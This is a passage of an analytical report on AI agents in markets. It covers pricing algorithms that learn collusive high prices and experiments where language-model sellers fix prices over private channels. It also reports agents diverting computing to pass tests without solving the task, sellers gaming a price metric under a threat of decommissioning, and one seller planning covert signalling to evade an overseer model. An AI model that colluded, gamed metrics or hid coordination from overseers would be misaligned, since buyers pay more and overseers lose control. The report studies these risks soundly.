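Counterparties can refuse deals that would leave them worse off than no deal, so an agent that wants to trade has to offer something they will accept. For that reason, and because ordinary sellers do the same, omitting counterparties' interests from an agent's objective may not matter much. But the ability to refuse doesn't help the buyer at 70, who loses the trade by refusing, or people affected by a trade who have no say in it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a purchasing agent's order can change a rival's revenue and, if the item matters for safety, the risk that workers face, though neither the rival nor the workers had any part in the delegation.

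However, an objective that included everyone's interests would not necessarily be better. If two sellers' agents also tried to raise each other's profits, they would stop undercutting each other. Competition works because sellers ignore their rivals' interests, so the harm comes from leaving out the interests of buyers and bystanders.

Most agents are too small to move prices on their own. If a shop charges 100 for something the shop next door sells for 70, it will sell nothing, however capable its agent is. But a small seller can have power over a narrow part of a market, for example if she has the only pump that fits a broken machine. Even when no single agent has that much power, many similar agents can move a price together.

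The easiest claim to dispute is that nothing corrects the result. A newcomer could offer a lower price to the buyers turned away at 100, which should make the harm short-lived where entry is cheap. Entry helps less if the newcomer rents the same pricing software. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high.

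Prices can also restrain agents directly. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem, that gives them a "proxy score". As agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. An extra unit of useful computing then earns more, which draws some capacity back to useful work.

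This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. The loss would cut profits but not the proxy score, and each firm takes the risk as given because its own contribution is negligible. The economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers produced only a low-diversion outcome, but this is weak evidence that diversion would stay low.

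Pinter's agents are unfaithful, since they use their owners' capacity for something unauthorised. But the mechanism works only because profit is one of their goals. A faithful agent that maximises profit will respond to a harm it causes only if the harm reduces its profit, and in the failed-trade example the harm increases it.

Reputation and law face more practical obstacles. A buyer who walked away from a price of 100 has no broken promise or faulty product to warn others about. Liability has to be assigned to someone, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how a vendor's page, the search that retrieved it, the model, the agent's permission to order and a lax review process can jointly cause one bad order. Without a record of these steps, nobody can apportion the blame.

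Better market design might succeed where these fail. Kilenthong and Townsend's *A Market Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* proposes separate exchanges that fix prices in advance and charge or compensate people for the right to trade there. Traders would then pay for their effect on prices, and no regulator would have to calculate a tax.

A shop could make the failed trades happen in a similar way. Before buyers know how much they will want the good, it could sell them a membership for 12 that lets them buy at 70. The membership would be worth 15 to them on average, and the shop would earn 22 per member instead of 20. A profit-maximising agent would do this without being told to if it were free to sell memberships. But many buyers already know how much they want the good when they arrive, and those who value it at 70 would refuse to join.

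Surplus need not fall even if all the premises hold, because an agent that moves prices can move them in a helpful direction. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 analysis by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what agents choose and what consumers prefer pushes prices down, which can leave consumers better off even after losses from the agents' mistakes. The argument therefore shows only that harm is possible and that nothing in the agent's objective prevents it. How often harm occurs has to be measured in each market.

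### Many copies of one agent

If one shopping agent refuses to pay more than £195 for a used dishwasher, it gets a poor machine and only its principal suffers. If most buyers use that agent, £195 becomes the going price. Owners of good machines stop listing them, and a buyer who would have paid £205 finds only poor ones.

Copying also stops agents' mistakes from cancelling out in prices, because the mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge what their principals would pay, typically by £50. If their mistakes are independent and unbiased, their average estimate will be off by only about 50p. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistake, the average will be off by £50, and prices will shift with it.

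Many copies of an agent can also exhaust a shared resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 15 tables each, and 200 parties want dinner. If only one party has such an assistant, it takes 20 of the 300 tables, and everyone else can still book. If every party has one, the first 15 assistants take all 300 tables and the other 185 parties cannot book. Unless the extra bookings are cancelled in time, 285 tables stay empty, because the 15 parties use only one table each.

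Hammond and colleagues worry about savings for the same reason. An assistant that moves its user's money to whichever bank pays the most interest helps the user, but if enough assistants do so at once, they could cause a run on the other banks.

Putting all the copies under one controller would not reliably help. The controller would take account of its own effect on prices, but it would use that knowledge for its own ends. In an extension of Pinter's model, a single controller directs the AI capacity of many firms. It has a reason to divert more, because diversion lowers its firms' wage bill, and a reason to divert less, because diversion exposes them to a common loss, so total diversion can rise or fall.

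### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among several agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how similar the agents' goals are. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. *Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

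On this definition, the failed trade is a conflict, because the seller and the buyer at 70 would both have gained from trading at 65. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to private information. They cite a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that efficient trade can't be guaranteed when buyer and seller each know only their own value for the good. More capable agents would not necessarily solve this, since each side would still have to weigh a better price against the risk that the other refuses.

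Making agents more loyal to their principals would not solve the problem, because the principals want different things, and it might make the problem worse. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal often gains by sending an agent that is less desperate for a deal. AI makes such agents easy to create, and if both sides send one, the agents may destroy the surplus they are bargaining over.

The restaurant bookings are also an example of conflict, since each user gains from a habit that leaves diners as a group worse off. Miscoordination is probably rarer in markets because traders seldom share a goal, but it could easily happen inside a firm. For example, a retailer might give each of its warehouses a buying agent, and the agents might bid against one another for the same container of dishwashers.

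Hammond and colleagues used a driving example to demonstrate the general problem. They trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

Crashes fit none of the three categories. Hammond and colleagues place the 2010 crash in American markets under network effects and destabilising dynamics, which they treat as risk factors rather than failure modes.

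The two shops whose shared program charges 6 are the standard case of collusion. Between the shops, that price is successful cooperation. If the buyers count as a party too, it is also a conflict, because it eliminates 8 of surplus that the shops and buyers could have shared. Hammond and colleagues add that collusion usually suggests secrecy and often a broken law, but a pricing program can arrive at 6 by trial and error without either.

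## High prices learned by pricing algorithms

Suppose the two shops from the earlier example each buy their own pricing program instead of sharing one. Each program maximises only its own shop's profit, and the two can't exchange messages. At the monopoly price of 6, each shop earns 8 but could earn more by undercutting the other, so competition should bring the price down to 2. But in simulated markets like this, learning programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level.

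Researchers have found three ways that sellers' pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices. The algorithms may learn to punish price cuts. Their learning may be synchronized, so that neither discovers that a cut would be profitable. Or one seller may stick to a fixed way of pricing that makes a high price the other's most profitable response. Most economists would call only the first of these collusion, but buyers pay more in all three cases.

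### How Q-learning works

Much of this research uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table. Each row is a *state*, here the prices both shops charged last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates all the profit that will follow from charging *a* in state *s*, with later profit counting for less. After each period the program revises one entry:

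new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

- *s* is the state in which the program chose its price, and *a* is that price.
- *π* is the profit it earned in that period.
- *s′* is the next state, *a′* stands for any price the program could charge there, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the largest entry in that row.
- *δ*, the discount factor, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. It lies between 0 and 1.
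- *α*, the learning rate, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one result moves the entry.

The program usually charges the price with the largest entry in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, because it can't learn about prices it never tries. These random choices become rarer over time.

For example, let *δ* be 0.95 and *α* be 0.15, and suppose both shops charge 6. A steady profit of 8 is worth 8 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 160, so suppose the entries for staying at 6 and for cutting to 5 are both 160. One program tries 5 at random. It sells 5 units at a margin of 3 and earns 15, nearly twice the usual profit. But the other program responds to price cuts by lowering its own price, so the best entry in the new row is only 140. The entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 160 + 0.15 × (15 + 0.95 × 140) = 158.2. This is less than 160, so the program goes back to 6. If the other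 program never reacted, the best entry in the new row would be 160, the entry for cutting would rise to 161.05, and the high price would start to break down.

The other program can learn to cut its price without a goal of punishing anyone. A shop that stays at 6 while its rival charges 5 sells nothing, so a lower price will eventually have a higher value in the program's table for that state.

### The founding experiment

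In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues were the first to document clearly that independent pricing programs can learn collusive strategies. They simulated two firms selling different versions of a product, which each firm made at a cost of 1 per unit. Buyers could choose either version or neither. Firm 1 sold *x*₁ ÷ (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1) units, where each firm's *x* is *e* raised to the power 4 × (2 − its price), and the 1 represents the option of not buying. Under this model, called *logit demand*, a small price cut wins some but not all of the rival's customers. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

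The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, running from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and based each choice only on the two prices from the previous period. Each table therefore had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. A session ended once the highest-valued price in every row of both tables had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Nearly all the sessions met this condition, after between about 400,000 and several million periods.

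They measured the outcome by *profit gain*:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the two-shop market, competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 8 per shop. If both shops charge 4, each earns 6, and the profit gain is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. But a price of 4 is halfway between the competitive price of 2 and the monopoly price of 6, so profit gain can make a price rise look larger than it is.

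The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90% across the combinations, and was 85% at the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. The table below applies their demand formula to three prices, with both firms charging the same price.

| Price | Profit per firm | Profit gain | Buyers' gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 1.77 | 0.321 | 0.86 | 0.449 | 0.070 |
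| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.159 |

At a price of 1.77, buyers have 0.266 less surplus than under competition. Firms gain about three-quarters of that as extra profit. The harm to the market as a whole is the rest, about 6% of the total surplus under competition, which neither buyers nor firms receive.

Calvano and colleagues also tested conditions in which collusion should be impossible. Programs without memory can't punish a rival's price cut, and their profit gains were modest. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also priced nearly competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the coarse price grid could account for 12 of those 16 percentage points.

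High prices also persisted under many changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and it stayed above 70% when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. High prices were less robust when a rival entered and left the market at random, which brought the profit gain below 60% and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### The forced price cut

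Programs may charge high prices because they have learned to sustain them, or because they have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of programs settle, then forced one to charge, for a single period, whatever price would earn it the most in that period. The other program kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own strategy in the next period.

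If both programs had settled at 1.78 and one cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. The program that had made the cut charged slightly more than its rival in that period, but still less than 1.78. The two then climbed back together, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced that program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. Across all sessions, such cuts reduced profit more than 95% of the time.

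After small forced price cuts, both programs went even lower than the forced price before recovering, which suggests that prices weren't just drifting back to a resting point. Calvano and colleagues also found that harsher punishment went with higher profit gains across their settings.

Unlike firms in many textbook models of collusion, the programs in the study never punished a price cut forever. This is probably because each program tries low prices at random while it learns, so permanent punishment would soon leave both stuck at low prices. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's along the path that prices took. The average loss from not replying perfectly was only 0.2%, so a more sophisticated rival would have had little to exploit.

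### Learning in step

Programs can also reach high prices without observing each other. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) model competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm charges either a high or a low price. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The programs are *bandits*, which record only the average payoff from each of their own actions. They have no data on the rival's price or on whether a rival exists.

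Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical bandits that make no random choices always end up at the high price. Both try the high price and record a payoff of 0.6, then both try the low price and record 0.3. From then on, both choose the high price. Neither ever records the payoff of 1 for undercutting the other, because they always choose the same price at the same time.

If both programs keep making some random choices forever, the high price never lasts. Eventually one program charges the low price while the other charges the high one, and the cheaper program earns 1. The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, and with enough independent trials both programs' records show this. If the programs gradually stop making random choices, as they do in most Q-learning experiments, the outcome depends on luck in the early rounds.

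A firm has little reason to use a program that never stops choosing some prices at random, since it would keep charging prices that appear worse. Douglas and colleagues show that some programs can end up at high prices, and these are also the programs that perform best in the long run when only one firm is learning. Slight differences between two competing firms' programs, such as in how they break ties, may not be enough to lower prices.

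Calvano and colleagues doubt that such errors matter much in practice, because firms would soon discard a program that missed large profits. That seems right for a large retailer that tests its prices. But a small seller who runs a standard bandit may never learn how much profit she is missing, because her records contain no cases of undercutting.

Brown and MacKay (2023) recommended banning programs that base their prices on competitors' prices. Such a ban would prevent the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed, but it would not affect Douglas and colleagues' bandits, which don't base their prices on competitors' prices.

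### High prices without threats

High prices can arise without punishment or a mistake by the learner. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study two sellers who serve one buyer. The buyer always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. Production is free, so the competitive price is close to 0.

The first seller commits to a program with *no regret*, meaning that over a long run, no single fixed price would have earned it noticeably more against the prices its rival charged. A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, also requires that the program could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one price with another, such as charging 0.5 every time it charged 0.6. Hartline, Long and Zhang showed in 2024 that prices become competitive if both sellers meet the stricter standard.

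In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the second seller draws her price each period at random from a fixed distribution and ignores everything the first seller, a learning program, does. Suppose she charges 1 in 37% of periods and spreads the rest over lower prices, so that her chance of charging more than any price *p* between 0.37 and 1 is 0.37 ÷ *p*. If the program charges *p*, it earns *p* × 0.37 ÷ *p* = 0.37 on average. Its average earnings are the same at every price in that range because a lower price wins more often but brings in proportionally less per sale.

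The second seller can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice by very slightly adjusting the probabilities in her lottery. The learner settles on that price, and she undercuts it in 63% of periods. Each seller earns about 0.37 on average, so the buyer pays about 0.74, which matches the figure suggested by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical work.

The lottery can't contain a threat, because it doesn't depend on what the learner does. A lottery can still be chosen so that, against a program with no swap regret, neither seller could earn more by changing her program. The lottery doesn't have to be exact, because prices end up high as long as the second seller earns at least what random pricing would bring her.

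In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Hartline objects that this isn't collusion, which he argues requires two parties who each have some way of refusing. He would allow only programs with no swap regret. The second seller would fail that rule because, given the learner's actual prices, she would have earned far more by always charging slightly less. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) likewise argues that she would fail a regret audit. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, replies that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

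Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, and the disagreement is mostly about whom to hold responsible. Learning alone does not explain the high prices, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices in this market become competitive when both sellers use any of several common no-regret programs. Since the buyer purchases one unit whatever the price, a high price in their model only transfers money from the buyer to the seller.

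### How long learning takes

The most serious practical objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if each period lasts an hour.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs take a long time to settle, but noted that profits start to rise long before then and that firms could train programs in simulation before using them. Simulation has limited benefit because each program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In financial markets, where a period can be a fraction of a second, millions of periods could pass within days.

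Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether a newer algorithm would learn faster. He used *soft actor-critic*, in which one neural network estimates what each price is worth and another chooses the price. A result at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates one estimate at a time. Frick kept the market of the 2020 experiment but allowed any price in the range. He ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or just under six years at one period an hour.

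By the end, 36% of forced price cuts were unprofitable. Frick's abstract describes this as a share of simulations, but the tests count each of the two programs separately. After unprofitable cuts, he found the familiar pattern of a short punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices. The gain from profitable cuts was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

The 36% is weaker evidence of punishment than it appears. At 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable. A firm charging close to the competitive price gains almost nothing by cutting it, so an unprofitable cut there doesn't indicate punishment. The average profit gain at 50,000 periods was only about 30%, with a range of 10% to 60%, while programs that picked prices at random from the allowed range would have achieved about 40%. The result shows that punishment can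 emerge this quickly, but not that it usually does.

Frick's market also makes high prices easier for the algorithms to learn. The two firms are identical, demand and costs never change, no firm enters or leaves, and neither firm can run out of stock. With three firms, the average profit gain fell to about 25%. With four firms, punishment took about 100,000 periods to make a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

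Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if each period lasts an hour. But it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so a rival that learned to undercut it could easily exploit it.

Frick discusses two further criticisms. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave programs enough economic knowledge to estimate what every other price would have earned in each period. These programs learned much faster and typically converged to the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues (2022) questioned whether firms would choose Q-learning at all, since a rival could exploit it during training. Frick's experiment doesn't settle this, because it starts with both firms already committed to learning programs.

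Programs that start with no knowledge of pricing seem unlikely to learn to punish price cuts in an ordinary retail market before their owners lose patience. Slow learning is less of an obstacle where prices change many times a minute, or where sellers use programs that start with some knowledge of pricing, such as language models.

### Sellers who don't use the software

In most markets, some sellers still set prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, ask whether one such seller can bring prices down. In their model, the cheapest of *N* sellers takes the whole market, the highest possible price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. All the sellers start with pricing programs whose strategies are best replies to one another. Then one seller switches to pricing by hand, which the model represents as a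 no-regret strategy.

If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1) ÷ *N*, which is 0.52 with 5 sellers, 0.33 with 10, and 0.10 with 50. The sellers share a total profit of at most 1, so a seller at or below the median was earning at most 2 ÷ *N*. Her original program was a best reply, so she can't earn noticeably more by switching to a no-regret program. But a no-regret seller always captures a certain share of the market's total profit, however many rivals she has. If her profit is small, the total must be small too, and in this model the total equals the market price.

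When several sellers switch, the limit depends on how many do so, whoever they are. It is 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

With only two sellers, though, the limit for a single switch is 0.85, which protects buyers very little. The result also assumes that the programs can't detect which seller has switched. If they can adapt to the switch, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. People who price by hand also may not behave like no-regret learners.

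Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that broadly agree with the theory. Normann and Sternberg (2022) and Werner (2024) found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. But Schauer and Schnurr (2023) found that prices could be lower in markets with both human and algorithmic sellers than in markets with only human sellers, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

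### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a *Journal of Political Economy* paper by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu on the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations. The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in a station's pricing behaviour, such as in how often it changed its prices. They then compared margins before and after these shifts.

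According to Frick's summary, stations' average margins rose by almost a third when they and their nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted alone. Douglas and colleagues likewise report that prices in two-station markets rose when both stations used algorithms.

If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should also have benefited. Some of the inferred adoption dates must be wrong, but random errors would tend to hide the effect. A change of management could alter a station's pricing habits and margin together, but such changes would explain this pattern only if they affected neighbouring stations at about the same time.

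The study can't show how the stations' programs reached higher prices. Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, as they would if the programs were learning, but Q-learning needs far more time than that. German stations change prices about once an hour, so two years is only about 17,500 periods, roughly a third of what Frick's programs had. The stations may have used programs with more built-in knowledge, or the software may have raised prices through something other than learned punishment. The pace isn't unique to software either, since the human petrol retailers studied by Byrne and de Roos (2019) took a similar time to learn to coordinate.

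Evidence from other markets is thinner. Collina and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wieting and Sapi that links algorithms to higher prices. The Bank of England's figures on British hotels, described earlier, suggest the opposite. But a sector-wide average could easily hide an increase that occurs only where neighbouring hotels all use the software, the pattern the German study found.

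## Price coordination by language-model sellers

A Q-learning program starts with an empty table and needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how to keep prices high. A language model already has a good deal of business knowledge, because its training text is full of advice about discounts, profit margins and price wars. It also adapts to a market without retraining, because the software that runs the agent puts recent prices and profits into each request, and the model uses them in its next answer. An agent can therefore react sensibly to a rival in its second period of trading, so the objection that learning takes too long mostly does not apply to language models.

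Agents that run on the same model also tend to start at the same price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested pricing agents on cheap models from four developers and recorded what each agent charged in the first period, before it had seen any other price. All 220 agents on Google's Gemini opened at 3.00, and all 220 on Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Sellers who rent the same model can therefore start with matching high prices, and they then only have to avoid undercutting each other to keep prices high. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) studies this situation in theory, using a model of the market in which two sellers rely on one pre-trained language model and a parameter represents the language model's internal bias.

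### Two instructions, two prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Each firm had its own agent, running on GPT-4. In every period the agent received:

- a statement of its goal;
- its cost per unit and a warning not to price above a certain ceiling;
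- both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods;
- the notes it had written for itself one period earlier.

Each agent then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not exchange messages. They did not know the demand formula, and nobody told them that their rival was also a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the goal. In both, they told the agent that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit, and that it should explore many pricing strategies. In the first version, P1, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the second, P2, they added that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales, and that the agent should settle on a strategy only once it was confident that it would earn the most profit. Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

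Each version had 21 runs of 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and had a profit gain of about 0.55. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, the agents consistently answered yes, so the difference doesn't come from P2 agents knowing something that P1 agents didn't.

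A shopkeeper could write either instruction in good faith. Checking first might reassure her, since GPT-4, when asked directly, promised not to help form a cartel. In both versions, what the owner wants differs from what is good for everyone, but a few words about undercutting, which she would probably not notice, change how much buyers pay.

High prices persisted when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm had a better product. They also persisted when a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, though the P1 agent charged more and earned less. A third instruction stated that profit received sooner is better than profit received later. In theory, this should weaken collusion because the threat of a future price war matters less. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than under P2.

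In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79. The profit gain works out to 0.43, which is clearly above the competitive level but apparently well below GPT-4's with the same instruction.

### Fear of price wars

Of the 88,419 sentences about plans in the agents' notes, 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these expressed a wish to avoid one, and about 60% of them came from P1 agents. This pattern fits the higher P1 prices, but a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer.

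Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans an agent writes for itself affect its prices. They returned to early points in finished runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it set a price again. Prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038. Deleting the other notes can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the content of the plan does influence the price. The effect is modest, a little under a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices.

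It is less clear whether the agents punish price cuts. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was lower by an estimated 0.01 and a P2 agent's by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider these estimates consistent with reward and punishment, but the responses look too weak to deter price cuts. If the P1 estimates hold for a permanent cut of 0.10, the rival would eventually lower its price by only about 0.02. A firm that cut from 1.77 to 1.67 in this market would then earn about 0.336 per period instead of 0.321. The agents may have reacted more harshly to larger cuts, which the average would not show. If they did not, they were avoiding a price war that their rivals would probably not have started.

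### Markets with several models

Most experiments give every seller the same model. Lee varied the mix in a four-firm version of the same market, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model, all at their lowest reasoning setting. Lee told each model to maximise cumulative profit over the long run. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods, and the figures below are averages over the last 50 periods. The last column, calculated from Lee's figures, shows how much lower buyers' gain plus sellers' profit was than under competition.

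| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
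| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Markets with Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods and stayed there. Buyers' surplus was 0.52 lower than under competition. Sellers gained 0.38 of that, and the remaining 0.14, about a tenth of the total surplus, was lost to both. As the report's argument predicts, the sellers caused this harm while following their instructions and without lying.

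The GPT markets did far more damage. Their prices never settled, and in 14 of 20 runs they drifted well above the monopoly level, where so many buyers leave that the sellers earn less than they would by competing. About 60% of the surplus disappeared, compared with 13% under a monopoly. These agents failed even at their own objective, so the result is more like a software fault than faithful pursuit of a bad objective. Four of the 20 Gemini runs also ended far above the monopoly price, settling at the agents' opening price of 3.00.

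Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together produced the highest profit gain of all. Markets with one of each model were close to competitive, but they also contained the erratic GPT agent, which may explain their low prices as much as diversity does. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as identical pairs. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more sceptical that such collusion would last.

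Punishment for undercutting seems to play little part in these high prices. After period 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers kept charging less than the Gemini sellers (1.79 versus 1.85) and had a larger profit gain (0.87 versus 0.59).

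Lee compares this to *price leadership*, in which one firm keeps the price up and others profit by charging slightly less. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four models together, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. The seller who raises the price may therefore gain less from it than its rivals do. Buyers also gain little from slight undercutting, since 1.79 is still far above the competitive price of 1.33.

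### With and without a private channel

Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee let sellers exchange messages. Anthropic tested the effect of messages in a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by round 3 the group had explicitly agreed on price floors.

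Without the channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but whether it is depends on the price, since sellers who all charge 10.01 rather than 20 are competing hard. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the number of runs or the models, so the agreed price floors are stronger evidence of collusion.

Similar agents can also fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could send messages, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which left them all worse off.

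The LessWrong post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes simulated auctions in which the models' only goal was to maximise profit. Models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. In one case, a seller proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next cycle.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. Five buyers each valued a single lot of metal at 100 dollars, and five sellers each valued one at 80 dollars. Each trader could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, so at most 150 trades were possible. All the traders were language-model agents, and the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 in every condition described below.

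The number of trades in the last column is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per trade.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
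| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

Agrawal and colleagues treat 90, the midpoint, as the competitive price. Each trade creates 20 dollars of surplus whatever the price, so total surplus falls only when trades don't happen. Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, appear to have traded about half as often, and earned less in total. Their buyers were also worse off. The drop in sellers' profit could be due to chance, since there were only about ten sessions per condition and the profit ranges overlap.

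The pressure from the CEO is a good example of an objective misspecified for its own principal. The sellers received a message saying that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission agents that didn't keep healthy margins. An average price doesn't reflect the number of trades. The sellers raised their prices to about 96 and seem to have sold very little. They gave the CEO the high average he had asked for, but the company would have wanted more trades, and the buyers wanted them too.

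The overseer, another model, read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters. Prices fell, although some sellers kept signalling with "~" for an unchanged price or "↓" for a cut. One planned to sound out the others without appearing to fix prices, which is close to deceiving the overseer. Prices stayed high when sellers had an overseer but also received the CEO's message.

### Prompts optimised for profit

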